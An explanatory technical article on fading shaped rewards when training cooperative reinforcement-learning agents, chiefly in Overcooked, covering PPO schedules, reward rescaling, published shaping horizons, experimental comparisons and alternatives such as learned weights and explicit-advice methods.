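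Lowering the weight doesn't necessarily weaken the habit either. PPO often rescales the differences between actions to a standard size in each batch, as Pham and colleagues' version does. If the dish reward is the only reward the pair ever receives, lowering it from 3 points to 0.03 shrinks every return but doesn't change which actions look better. After rescaling, the updates are nearly as large as before and still reinforce the loop.

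When α reaches zero, the cooks earn nothing from the loop. They aren't earning any other reward either, so they are back where a team without stage rewards starts, except that they explore less. PPO commonly includes an entropy bonus, a small incentive to keep the choice of actions random, which may gradually break up the old routine. The cooks would then play randomly, which was the original problem.

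Fading works best for a team that already delivers some soups before the threshold. The cooks can then compare deliveries with the loop, and deliveries become relatively more rewarding as the stage-reward weight falls. But the cooks may keep a poor division of labour, such as carrying every onion around the counter, if it is also an equilibrium under the sparse reward.

The time left for relearning matters too. If a linear fade lasts the whole run, making soup is the better choice only for the last 36% of training when one cook repeats the loop, and only for the last 15% when both do. In either case, the pair never trains on the sparse reward alone. Pham and colleagues' Atari runs also fade the bonus over the whole run. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls linearly too, so the agent changes least when its reward is closest to the true one. With the bonus at four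 times its standard strength, their agent finished at a median of 99.5%, compared with 152.6% for the agent without a bonus. This was a single seed, but the agent had not recovered by the end of the run, when the bonus had faded to zero.

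## How is the fading carried out in cooperative training?

Fading takes only a few extra lines in an ordinary training program. The program keeps the sparse and stage rewards apart until just before each update, then adds them with a weight that depends on how far training has progressed. For a linear fade, the weight at step t is

α(t) = max(0, 1 − t/H),

where H is the shaping horizon, the number of steps after which the weight reaches zero.

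### The training loop

With PPO, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Let the current policies play a batch of steps, usually in many copies of the kitchen at once.
2. For every step, record what each agent observed and did, the sparse reward, and each agent's stage reward. Keep the two kinds of reward separate.
3. Calculate α from t, the total number of steps played so far.
4. Give agent i the reward rᵢ = r_sparse + α · r_stage,ᵢ for each step in the batch.
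5. Update the policy and the critic with these rewards, then discard the batch.
6. From time to time, let the agents play test episodes without learning, and count only the sparse reward.
7. Go back to step 1 until the run has used up its steps.

If the cooks share their stage rewards, r_stage,ᵢ is the same for both.

The counter t has to include the steps from every copy of the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues ran 30 copies in parallel for self-play and updated after every 12,000 steps, or one 400-step episode from each copy. With a horizon of 2.5 million steps, α falls by 0.0048 per update and reaches zero after about 208 updates. If a program counted steps in only one copy, the fade would take 75 million steps in total, and the run would probably end with most of the stage rewards still in place.

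### One soup through the fade

With the usual values, a soup earns 17 points in stage rewards and 20 on delivery. During the fade it is worth 20 + 17α points, or 37 at the start, 28.5 halfway through and 20 at the end. A pair that makes soup at a constant rate earns 46% less training reward by the end. To keep that reward constant, it would have to be making 85% more soup by then.

This makes training curves easy to misread. Suppose that a pair improves from 9 soups per episode to 12 during the second half of the fade:

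| Share of the fade completed | α | Points per soup | Soups per episode | Training reward | Delivery reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 28.5 | 9 | 257 | 180 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 24.25 | 10 | 243 | 200 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 12 | 240 | 240 |

The training reward falls throughout, although the pair delivers more soup at the end. A designer who saved the policy with the highest training reward would keep the one that makes 9 soups and discard the one that makes 12. Early in training, the reward can instead overstate progress, because it rises as the cooks learn to fill pots, even if they have delivered nothing. Test scores that count only deliveries avoid both mistakes.

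### Schedules in published work

Carroll and colleagues reduce the stage rewards linearly to zero, but the number of steps this takes, called the shaping horizon, varies by kitchen and training method. In self-play, the horizon is 3.5 million steps in Coordination Ring, a kitchen where the cooks circle a central counter, and 2.5 million in the other four kitchens. In population training, three agents train in every possible pairing, and a copy of the best agent with slightly altered settings replaces the worst. The horizons for this method range from 3 to 7 million steps. The process cannot alter the shaping horizon, so the designers had to choose it themselves.

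In four of the five kitchens, training with a model of a human player fades out the stage rewards while gradually replacing self-play with the human model. In Cramped Room, the stage rewards end after 1 million steps, when the human model accounts for only about a fifth of the training. In Counter Circuit, both fades end at 4 million steps. In all four kitchens, the stage rewards end no later than self-play, so once an agent trains only with the human model, it learns only from deliveries.

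*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent example, from research on agents that have to work with partners they have never met. The study tested whether a sequence model could adapt to a new partner using only a record of their earlier play, without further training. Its kitchens come from OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' version of the game, in which the cooks see only part of the room, and its code builds on JaxMARL. To produce the training data, Jing, Li and colleagues first trained a set of teammates with PPO, then trained a new main agent with each teammate and recorded how it learned. They faded the stage rewards linearly when training both the teammates and the main agents.

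The paper gives two different values for the main agent's horizon, H. The formula sets it to 15 million steps, while the list of settings has 60 million, the length of the whole run. The text describes a transition to pure sparse rewards by the end of training, which fits 60 million better. But 15 million is the horizon for the teammates, so either figure could be the mistake.

| Training | Fade ends after | Length of run | Steps left for deliveries alone |
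|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, population, Cramped Room | 3 million | 8 million | 5 million (63%) |
| The same, Asymmetric Advantages | 5 million | 11 million | 6 million (55%) |
| The same, Coordination Ring | 4 million | 5 million | 1 million (20%) |
| The same, Forced Coordination | 7 million | 8 million | 1 million (13%) |
| The same, Counter Circuit | 4 million | 6 million | 2 million (33%) |
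| Jing and colleagues, teammates | 15 million | 30 million | 15 million (50%) |
| The same, main agent, according to the formula | 15 million | 60 million | 45 million (75%) |
| The same, main agent, according to the settings | 60 million | 60 million | none |

Horizons measured in steps can be misleading when batch sizes differ. Jing and colleagues' main agent trains in 1,024 copies of the kitchen and updates every 262,144 steps, so it gets about 57 updates over a horizon of 15 million steps and about 229 over 60 million. The teammates use smaller batches and get about 229 updates in 15 million steps. That is close to the 208 in the self-play example above, where the horizon was only 2.5 million steps. The number of updates is a better guide to how gradually the reward changes for the learner, although it isn't perfect, because larger batches make each update more reliable.

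The teammates' schedule also affects which partners the main agent meets. Jing and colleagues save five versions of each teammate at even intervals so that the pool includes partners of different skill. If the last version comes from the end of the run, the first two come from steps 6 and 12 million, when α is 0.6 and 0.2, so those partners are still learning partly from stage rewards. A filter then keeps only versions with an average recorded return above 20, the value of one delivery. If that return includes stage rewards, a pair could pass without delivering anything. At the usual reward values, plating two soups when α is 0.6 earns 2 × 17 × 0.6 = 20.4 points.

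### When only the stage rewards are individual

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, combine a shared delivery reward with individual stage rewards. They use Burrito, a cooking game in which the tasks include chopping, grilling and washing plates. A delivery that matches an order earns 20 points plus 20 for each ingredient, and sometimes a tip. Each agent receives half of this, whoever made the delivery, but only the agent that completes a stage receives the reward for it. The weight on the stage rewards falls "toward zero" during training, and the final policy learns "primarily" from deliveries. It is unclear from this wording whether a small weight remains at the end.

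Splitting the delivery reward changes the effect of α. If each Overcooked cook received the full 20 points for a delivery, while stage rewards went only to the cook who did the work, the two cooks would together receive 40 + 17α points per soup. If they split the delivery reward, they receive 20 + 17α, so the same α gives the stage rewards twice as much influence relative to deliveries. A designer who copies a schedule from another project needs to check how that project divides the rewards.

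Fading also removes the conflict that individual stage rewards can create. In the earlier example, a cook that left the delivery to its partner could earn 6 points by putting two onions in the next pot. During a fade, this advantage is 6α points, so it falls to 3 halfway through and to zero at the end. Both cooks then have the same reward again, although either may have learned to avoid deliveries by then.

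### How long should the fade last?

If the stage rewards fade to zero before the run ends, the remaining time can be spent training on the delivery reward alone, but the team has to be delivering soup reliably long before their weight reaches zero.

A designer can estimate how long the team needs with a few trial runs at full weight. Suppose that the slowest of five runs starts delivering soup regularly after 2 million steps. A linear fade with a horizon of 2.5 million would have reduced α to 0.2 by then, and learning might also be slower with the reduced stage rewards. A horizon of 5 million would leave α at 0.6. Another option is to keep the weight at 1 for the first 2 million steps and start the fade afterwards. The horizon has to suit the slowest run rather than the average one, because a fixed schedule continues whether or not a particular team has made any soup. (Adaptive schedules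 use the team's own performance to decide when to lower the weight.)

The learning rate also matters. Jing and colleagues raise the main agent's learning rate during the first 10% of the run, then lower it to zero along a cosine curve. Suppose they trained a pair this way in the kitchen with the unguarded dish reward, where making soup becomes better than two cooks repeating the dish loop once α falls below about 0.15. With a horizon of 15 million steps, α reaches that level after 12.7 million steps, when the learning rate is still at 96% of its peak. With a horizon of 60 million, it does so after about 51 million steps, when the learning rate is down to 7%. The pair would then be much less likely to change its behaviour, even though 9 million steps remain.

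Carroll and colleagues lower the learning rate less when they train the agent with the human model. The rate ends at between a third and two thirds of its initial value, depending on the kitchen, so the agent can still learn at a reasonable pace after the stage rewards are gone.

### Linear, cosine or stepped

A linear fade lowers the weight on the stage rewards by the same amount at every step. It is easy to describe and reproduce because the horizon is its only setting. Its main drawback is that it starts at the beginning of training, when the team depends most on the stage rewards.

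A cosine fade starts and ends more gently:

α(t) = ½ [1 + cos(πt/H)] until step H, and 0 afterwards.

With a cosine curve, the weight is still 0.85 after a quarter of the fade, compared with 0.75 for a linear fade. After three quarters it is 0.15, compared with 0.25. In the kitchen with two looping cooks, soup-making becomes the better choice after 74% of a cosine fade, compared with 85% of a linear one. The cosine curve therefore gives the pair more time to learn from a reward that favours soup, but the weight changes fastest halfway through, at about 1.6 times the linear rate.

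A stepped fade holds the weight constant for a while, then drops it abruptly. Between drops, the critic can settle and the designer can compare training rewards fairly. But after each drop, the critic's predictions are too high until it adjusts. For a pair that makes a soup every 40 steps, the error is 17.2 points if α drops by 0.5 and 8.6 points if it drops by 0.25. With enough drops, the schedule is practically the same as a linear fade, which in the loop above also changes the weight only once per batch.

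### A fade that stops above zero

A designer might keep some of the stage rewards permanently if the team stops delivering soup without them. If the weight ends at 0.5, the final objective is the sparse reward plus half the stage rewards. A soup then earns 28.5 points, and the policy that maximizes this objective may not deliver the most soups.

Whether partly faded stage rewards still do harm depends on the kitchen. In the kitchen that accepts soups with one onion or three, the full stage rewards make the slower three-onion soup worth slightly more, but the one-onion soup becomes the better choice once the weight α falls below about 0.85. At a weight of 0.5, the one-onion soup is worth 60.5 points and the three-onion soup 57.6, so the remaining stage rewards do no harm. In the kitchen with the unguarded dish reward, the dish loop still earns more than soup-making at this weight.

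A fade that stops at a stage-reward weight of 0.5 needs the same checks as a constant weight of 0.5. One check is to compare the trained pair's return with that of a simple script, counting the stage rewards at their final weight in both returns.

### Rescaled rewards

Many training programs divide rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary, which keeps the values the critic predicts at a convenient size. This can interfere with a fade. If the estimate follows recent play closely and the team earns only stage rewards, the estimate shrinks along with α, so the fade has almost no effect until α reaches zero. If the team also delivers soup, the fade still works, because dividing both kinds of reward by the same number doesn't change their relative size.

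An estimate that averages over the whole run has a milder effect. If a pair makes soup at a steady rate throughout a linear fade, the final average reflects soups worth about 29 points, while a soup earns only 20 by then. The rescaled rewards are then about 30% smaller than intended. PPO separately rescales the differences between actions, which largely corrects this for the policy, but the critic still has to adjust.

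Rescaling the two kinds of reward separately is riskier. Before the first delivery, the sparse reward never varies from zero, so the program would divide the first 20 points by a number close to zero. Later, α would no longer reflect the real balance between the two rewards. The simplest solution is to add the rewards first and divide the sum by a fixed number, such as 20.

### Stored rewards

Methods that reuse a large store of old experience can mix rewards from different points in the fade. Suppose the store holds the last million steps and the fade horizon is 2.5 million steps. If the program saves only the summed reward, the stage rewards in the oldest entries are weighted 0.4 too high. After α reaches zero, the last stage reward takes another million steps to leave the store.

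For flat stage rewards, the program can solve this by saving the two rewards separately and applying the current α whenever it reuses an old step.

Jing and colleagues trained sequence models on recorded histories that include the delivery reward but not the stage rewards, and that cover only the first 100 steps of each 400-step episode. The histories show the main agent learning to fill pots, but not the reward that encouraged this. In the tests, the sequence models often did worse than random baselines and showed no clear improvement over time. Jing and colleagues also varied the length of the record and added the partner's actions to it, but these tests don't show whether the missing stage rewards contributed to the poor results.

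### Event rewards that should not fade

Some training programs also reward the same events to give a partner a lasting preference. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* uses one list of events, such as picking up a tomato or putting a dish on a counter, for both purposes. Stage rewards for these events help the agents learn the game. Rewards for the same events, with randomly chosen weights, form a hidden reward for a partner that might, for example, prefer tomatoes. The main agent learns to earn the task's reward alongside such partners.

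Fading the partner's hidden reward would remove its goal and the preference that the main agent is supposed to adapt to. The program therefore needs a separate weight for each agent and purpose, so that it can fade the main agent's temporary rewards while keeping the partner's preferences constant.

Yang and colleagues use event rewards in a similar way to create partners for testing. In Burrito, a partner may gain 20 points or lose 30 for delivering a dish, in addition to the sparse reward. If these extra rewards were removed, the sparse reward would encourage a partner trained to avoid deliveries to start making them.

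## What happened in experiments that removed, kept or faded the shaping?

Stage rewards and fading are separate choices and need separate tests. A designer can test whether stage rewards help by training one team on deliveries alone and another with faded stage rewards, but testing the fade requires comparing faded stage rewards with constant ones. The most detailed results for a cooperative team come from an experiment without stage rewards, and the clearest result on constant and decaying rewards comes from a single agent in a maze.

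### Overcooked with deliveries as the only reward

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing stage rewards in five Overcooked kitchens, using two methods that train an agent to work with a varied pool of partners. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, fills the pool with partners that have hidden preferences. Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP) encourages the partners to behave differently from one another.

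In the standard versions of both methods, the weight on the stage rewards falls to zero over the full 10 million training steps. Wang and colleagues also trained sparse versions, HSP-Sparse and MEP-Sparse, which were rewarded only for deliveries. They then paired each agent with 10 unfamiliar partners (15 in the kitchen with several recipes) and counted only delivery points. Episodes lasted 200 steps, half the usual length.

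| Kitchen | MEP-Sparse | MEP, faded | HSP-Sparse | HSP, faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 4.6 ± 1.4 | 40.3 ± 3.5 | 10.2 ± 10.1 | 41.1 ± 10.0 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 5.6 ± 10.6 | 16.6 ± 1.2 | −1.9 ± 1.7 | 29.4 ± 3.8 |
| Counter Circuit | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 1.9 ± 0.4 | 8.3 ± 4.6 | 21.4 ± 1.7 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 133.5 ± 3.8 | 127.4 ± 5.7 | 130.9 ± 5.2 | 134.0 ± 2.2 |
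| Bothway Coordination | 13.1 ± 3.7 | 22.8 ± 5.6 | 41.8 ± 37.0 | 55.0 ± 3.6 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between training runs. The faded versions average three runs, and the sparse versions presumably do too. (The overall scores that Wang and colleagues give for the sparse versions don't match the averages of their five kitchens, so the individual kitchens are the safer guide.)

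Stage rewards clearly helped in Coordination Ring, where agents trained with them delivered about two soups per episode and agents trained with sparse rewards alone delivered half a soup or less. In Counter Circuit, HSP did clearly better with stage rewards, but MEP averaged only about one soup in ten episodes with or without them. HSP also did clearly better with them in the kitchen with several recipes. In Asymmetric Advantages, they made no clear difference to either method.

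The other three comparisons are too noisy to settle with so few runs. In Bothway Coordination, both cooks can reach the onions and pots, but only one can reach the dishes and the serving area. HSP-Sparse averaged 41.8 there, with a standard deviation of 37. Scores of 63, 63 and 0 would give nearly the same figures, as would scores of 85, 20 and 20. In the first case, two of the three runs would have learned well without stage rewards.

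The negative score in the kitchen with several recipes comes from a penalty rather than the usual lack of reward. Delivering a soup that isn't on the list loses 10 points, so an agent that delivers the wrong soup by accident may learn to avoid deliveries before it finds out that they can earn points.

### Skilled partners make the first soup easier

The experiment doesn't show whether two beginners could learn from deliveries alone. Wang and colleagues filled the pool with partners that other researchers had already trained. A new agent could therefore receive its first 20 points from a soup its partner made, without discovering the recipe itself.

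This may explain the results in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a largely self-contained workspace. It also makes the scores there harder to interpret, because some of the roughly 130 points may come from soups the partner made alone.

Discovering how to make a soup may not have been the main obstacle in the other kitchens either. The agents trained only on sparse rewards may have left the work to a competent partner, as some of Carroll and colleagues' agents did. The drop in Coordination Ring could therefore come from poor exploration, poor credit assignment between agents, or both.

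Wang and colleagues' own method, CooT, doesn't use stage rewards either, yet it scored well above the sparse versions in most kitchens. It learns by imitating agents that already know how to work with their partners, so it never has to discover how to make soup. Its scores are therefore not evidence that agents learning from scratch can do without stage rewards.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports a failure in Forced Coordination that is closer to the beginners' problem. The software originally passed on only the delivery reward, and ordinary PPO could not learn the task within 1 million steps. The researchers then added each cook's own stage rewards at a constant weight of 0.5 in all their Overcooked experiments. Carroll and colleagues trained for 5 to 11 million steps, so a longer run might have succeeded without them. Because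 the weight stayed constant, this change provides no evidence about fading.

Adding a reward for teamwork doesn't guarantee reliable learning. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tests a bonus for handoffs, in which one agent puts an item down and another soon picks it up. Results with this bonus varied widely between random seeds. If nothing limits the bonus, two agents could also keep earning it by passing the same item back and forth. The experiment compares the bonus with a different training method, not with a faded version of the bonus.

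### A bonus that shrinks with each visit

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, compared constant and decaying shaping for a single agent. They built on the UCBVI algorithm, which records how often the agent has taken each action in each state and which states followed. It uses these counts to estimate how the task works. It adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, then calculates the best policy for the estimated task with the bonuses included. It recalculates the policy as the agent gains experience.

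In their version, UCBVI-Shaped, the designer provides Ṽ(s), a rough estimate of the return that the best policy would earn from state s. The algorithm uses this estimate in two ways:

- **It scales the bonus.** The bonus for taking action a in state s is roughly proportional to Ṽ(s)/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has done this before.
- **It limits the predicted values.** The algorithm never values a state at more than βṼ(s). The factor β has to be large enough that the true optimal value is never higher than this limit.

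The bonus falls to half its first-visit size after four visits, a tenth after 100 and a hundredth after 10,000. It therefore fades separately for each action in each state, and fastest where the agent goes most often. A cook in the soup kitchen that had picked up the same dish 10,000 times would get almost no bonus for doing so again, but would still get the full bonus for an action it had never tried. A fade based on the total number of training steps lowers both bonuses at the same rate.

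Gupta and colleagues prove that a good value estimate, Ṽ, can reduce how much an agent needs to explore. They bound the return lost during learning, and the bound holds with high probability. Its main long-run term depends on the states that the agent cannot rule out using Ṽ, rather than on every state. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, for example, a good estimate can spare it from exploring the half without the goal.

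The experiments tested UCBVI-Shaped in small mazes, the largest 10 by 20 squares, and averaged each result over three seeds. To study the effect of decay, the experiments gave the agent misleading shaping. The agent reached the goal with UCBVI-Shaped, which decays the shaping, but got stuck away from the goal when the shaping term Ṽ was added to the reward at constant strength.

This result fits the theory well, but the two versions differed in more than the decay. UCBVI-Shaped also limits the predicted values, and in Gupta and colleagues' learning-speed tests, this limit alone usually helped more than the scaled bonus alone. The trapped agent received Ṽ as a flat reward, without the deductions of potential-based shaping, so it kept earning reward by staying in a state with a high Ṽ.

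UCBVI also avoids one of the main difficulties with fading rewards in PPO. It calculates a new policy from its current estimates, so the agent can change its behavior as soon as the bonus no longer makes a place attractive. A PPO agent keeps behaving as it did before until it happens to try something better. The maze result therefore doesn't show that a pair of cooks would abandon the dish loop when its reward fades.

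The same method would also be difficult to use in a kitchen, because the positions of the cooks, onions, dishes and soups combine into far too many states to count. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the exact counts with a neural network's estimate of how unfamiliar a state was, learning was considerably slower. If a partner is still learning, its changing behaviour also makes the old counts a poor guide to what will happen next.

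Pham and colleagues compared constant and faded bonuses with PPO, but mostly on Atari games and not with cooperative teams.

### Fading in games with opponents

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues faded a dense reward in four one-on-one games. Simulated ants and humanoids raced each other to a goal, blocked an opponent, wrestled, or took and defended penalty kicks. The winner usually received 1,000 points and the loser -1,000. An untrained humanoid can hardly stand, let alone win, so the agents first received rewards for simple things such as moving forward and staying upright.

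The reward at step t was

r(t) = α(t) · s(t) + [1 − α(t)] · R,

where s(t) is the dense reward and R is the result of the game, which counts only at the last step. The weight α falls linearly to zero. In the usual Overcooked formula, deliveries have their full weight from the start. Here, the result has no weight at first and gains influence as the dense reward fades.

In a typical run, the agents trained with the dense reward for about 10–15% of the time. In Carroll and colleagues' population training, the fades took between 38% and 88% of the run. A short fade is less risky in a contest, because evenly matched opponents that can move properly will each win some games, so both can learn from the results. Two equally skilled cooks that cannot yet make soup both get zero reward, which gives them nothing to learn from.

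Bansal and colleagues report that their agents learn different behaviours if the dense reward doesn't fade. This comes closer to testing fading than Wang and colleagues' experiment does, but the agents had opponents and no teammates.

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compares dense and sparse rewards for racing drones, without fading the dense reward out. In simulated races, agents that trained against each other on a sparse reward beat agents trained with dense rewards. When agents trained alone, a sparse reward rarely beat a dense one. Adding a reward for beating the opponent to the dense reward didn't help and often led to more defeats, possibly because the two were hard to balance. Competition seems to have made the dense reward unnecessary, but cooperative agents don't have that competition.

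The checkpoint rewards in Google Research Football (2020), a simulated football game, are given once per episode and don't fade. Wang and colleagues also used this game to test CooT, but they compared the sparse and faded versions of HSP and MEP only in Overcooked.

### Two fading schedules in a team game

The closest comparison of fading schedules for a team comes from Pommerman, a game in which two pairs of players try to eliminate each other with bombs. In *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024) trained agents first against opponents that stood still, then against ones that moved, and finally against ones that also placed bombs. The agents moved to the next phase when they won 55% of their games. As in Bansal and colleagues' formula, the weight on the exploration reward decreased while the weight on the game's result increased.

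Instead of lowering α steadily, Huynh and colleagues tied it to the agents' performance:

α = 1 − tanh(1.2x),

where x is the average number of opponents eliminated per game. With no eliminations, α is 1. It drops to 0.17 at an average of one and to 0.02 at two. If the agents start doing worse, it rises again.

A comparison model used a linear fade instead of the performance-based schedule. Both models passed the first phase after about 5 million steps, and both did much worse when the opponents began to move. The performance-based schedule then raised the weight on exploration again, and the agents learned to beat the moving opponents. Agents trained with the linear schedule, which could not raise the weight, never passed the second phase.

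This supports the idea that a fixed fade can remove help too early, especially when the task becomes harder during training. But the evidence is limited, because Huynh and colleagues describe only one additional model and don't report multiple seeds. If each schedule succeeded half the time, a single pair of runs would still give this result one time in four. Huynh and colleagues also acknowledge that a better-tuned linear fade might improve the result. They did not test a constant exploration reward, so the experiment suggests that one kind of fade may work better than another, but it doesn't show that fading itself helps.

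### Different horizons, but no comparison between them

Researchers have trained agents in Overcooked with very different shaping horizons:

| Training | Shaping horizon | Length of run | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gessler and colleagues | 5 million | 10 million | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues, HSP and MEP | 10 million | 10 million | 0 |
| *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, partners | 100 million | 10 million | 0.9 |
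| The same, main agent | 100 million | 100 million | 0, or 0.5 in one kitchen |

The weight of 0.9 follows from the listed settings if the fade is linear. If those settings are correct, the partners trained with almost constant stage rewards, even though the program nominally faded them. (The partners with hidden preferences did not receive these stage rewards.)

The main agent's stage rewards fade only to half weight in Distant Tomato, a kitchen where onion and tomato soups earn the same but the tomatoes are further away. One of these rewards gives the agent 10 points, at full weight, for picking up a useful tomato. Even so, with a scripted partner that always put tomatoes in the pot, the HSP agent scored about 278 points, while agents trained with three other methods scored only about 14 to 30.

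All four methods used the same stage rewards, so the fade cannot explain the difference. An agent can earn the reward for a useful tomato only when a pot contains only tomatoes and still has room. One of the other methods, Fictitious Co-Play, trained its agent with partners that made only onion soup, so the agent would seldom have had a chance to earn this reward. Keeping a stage reward's weight high for longer can't teach a skill if the necessary situation doesn't come up during training.

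The scores in these papers can't show which horizon works best, because the kitchens, partners, training methods and run lengths also differ between papers. None of the papers compares several horizons in an otherwise identical experiment. Neither Jing and colleagues nor *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* compares fading with a constant weight.

### Has anyone isolated the effect of fading on a team?

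None of these studies isolates the effect of fading, which would require training the same cooperative team with constant and with faded stage rewards while keeping everything else the same. Wang and colleagues removed the stage rewards entirely, so their results support using them in some kitchens but can't show that fading was necessary. A constant weight might have produced the same or a larger gain.

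The number of runs matters especially here because a team may either discover how to make soup or never get started. If a fade is so fast that it prevents one team in three from learning, the chance that three independent runs all succeed is still (2/3)³, or about 30%, so a small experiment could easily miss the problem. An average over three runs can also look the same whether a schedule makes every team slightly worse or makes a few fail completely and leaves the rest unharmed.

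## What can replace a fixed fading schedule?

A fixed schedule lowers the shaping weight at the same rate whether or not the team has made any soup. Huynh and colleagues avoided this in Pommerman by tying the weight to the number of opponents eliminated, but they still wrote the formula by hand. Other methods learn the weight, keep the advice out of the reward, or change how far ahead the agents plan. A designer can also have a language model write several versions of the stage rewards and keep the one that produces the best team.

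### Learning the weight from its effect on the task

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply the shaping reward f by a weight z that can differ for every state and action:

r_shaped(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) · f(s, a)

The BiPaRS method alternates between improving the policy on the shaped reward and adjusting z to increase the true return, which excludes the shaping reward.

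The second step is difficult because the weight affects the true return only through the policy. The algorithm has to estimate how a slightly different weight would have changed the policy, and whether that change would have helped. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so it can respond to them directly. The second traces the effect of the weights through the latest policy update, and the third also traces it through earlier updates.

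One experiment tested the method with harmful shaping on a cart that has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. The agent loses 1 point when the pole falls, and the shaping subtracted another 0.1 points whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Agents that received this penalty at full weight did poorly throughout training. When the agent could push the cart with any force, the two methods that trace policy updates kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to what PPO achieved without shaping. The method with the extra input reached 130 steps. When the agent had only a few possible pushes, the two tracing methods did better than PPO without shaping. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

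The learned weights became negative, which turned the penalty for straightening the pole into a bonus, whereas a fade could only have removed the penalty. When the shaping was helpful, the weights rose from 1 to about 1.5 and 1.8 for the two tracing methods in one version of the task. The agent finishes training on a reward that contains more shaping than at the start, so BiPaRS does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

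Learning a separate weight for every state and action isn't always worthwhile. Hu and colleagues found that a single learned weight worked better and faster when the shaping was entirely helpful or entirely harmful. BiPaRS did best when the shaping was helpful while the pole leaned right and harmful while it leaned left.

The soup kitchen is harder for BiPaRS. In the pole task, a beginner loses a point at the end of nearly every episode, so BiPaRS soon has evidence of which weights help. Two cooks stuck in the dish loop deliver nothing, and their true return stays at zero even if the dish reward changes slightly, so BiPaRS has no evidence for lowering the weight. A fixed fade would at least remove the reward for the loop.

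### A teacher that sets the weights

*Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a robotics method, trains a second agent, the teacher, to weight the auxiliary rewards of the first, the student. At each training iteration, the teacher receives measurements of the student's performance and chooses a weight for each auxiliary reward. The student trains on its main reward plus the weighted auxiliary rewards. The teacher's reward is the student's main reward, so it learns to choose weights that improve performance on the actual task.

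In a kitchen, the measurements could include the number of onions, dishes and deliveries per episode. Once the cooks fill pots reliably, the teacher could lower the onion reward and raise the reward for putting soup in a dish. A single fading weight can't do this because it lowers both rewards together.

But the teacher also faces sparse rewards. If the main reward comes only from deliveries, the teacher gets no reward, and so can't learn which weights are useful, until the first soup is delivered. It also has few choices to learn from. In the earlier example of a fade that lasts 208 updates, a teacher that chose weights once per update would make only 208 choices, and the effect of each might not appear until many updates later.

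### Advice that changes actions but not rewards

Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to make any stage reward safe by converting it into a potential. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, trains a second value function Φ(s, a) on the advice with its sign reversed, while the agent learns the task. The shaping reward is then the usual difference,

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the next action. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

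Φ(s, a) = −R_advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R_advice(s, a), so the agent receives exactly the advice the designer wrote. If the advice is 3 points for every dish pickup, the agent again receives 3 points for every pickup, and the dish loop is again worth 147.8.

The guarantee fails because this potential depends on the action, so the values of the actions in a state no longer all fall by the same amount. To recover the original ranking, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each action's value before it compares the actions.

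Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that the agent needed to add back only the initial potential, so no correction would be necessary if Φ started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this holds only for the first step, and that the agent has to add the current potential afterwards. They tested both versions on a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The corrected version reached the best policy, but the original did not, even when they raised the initial rate of random actions from 10% to 30% or 50%.

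However, when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without advice. Φ becomes more negative as the agent learns it from positive advice. By the time the agent adds Φ back, its value is often lower than the one used in the shaping reward, so the correction penalises the actions that the advice recommends.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, which keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns Q from the task's reward alone and learns Φ separately. It then chooses the action with the highest

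Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Subtracting Φ favours the advised actions because Φ has the opposite sign to the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the agent chooses actions using Q alone.

Because the reward used to learn Q never changes, the agent doesn't have to keep revising its estimates as it would with a fading reward. With good advice, PIES also learned faster than the agent without advice, both on the 20-by-20 grid and in the pole task.

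PIES still uses a fixed schedule, and the best schedule depended on the advice. On the small grid, the best tested value of C was 50 with good advice and 5 with bad advice, so the bad advice disappeared after about five episodes. A designer who already knows whether the advice is good has little need for the method's protection.

Bad advice could also leave a pair of cooks with no experience of deliveries by the time ξ reaches zero, as a faded reward can. PIES also needs a value for every action, but PPO's critic normally estimates only the value of each state, so a designer would have to change PIES before using it with PPO in Overcooked.

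### Dropping the advice when it stops helping

In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) replace PIES's schedule. At the start of every episode, the agent chooses whether to follow the advice or act on what it has learned from the task's reward. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it doesn't know.

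Their simplest rule, Lazy PIES, runs each episode with or without the advice, with equal probability. It drops the advice permanently once the average return from advised episodes falls below the average from unadvised ones. In a kitchen with good advice, the first soups would probably come from advised episodes, so the advice would stay. It would be dropped once the cooks earned more on average without it, however long that took.

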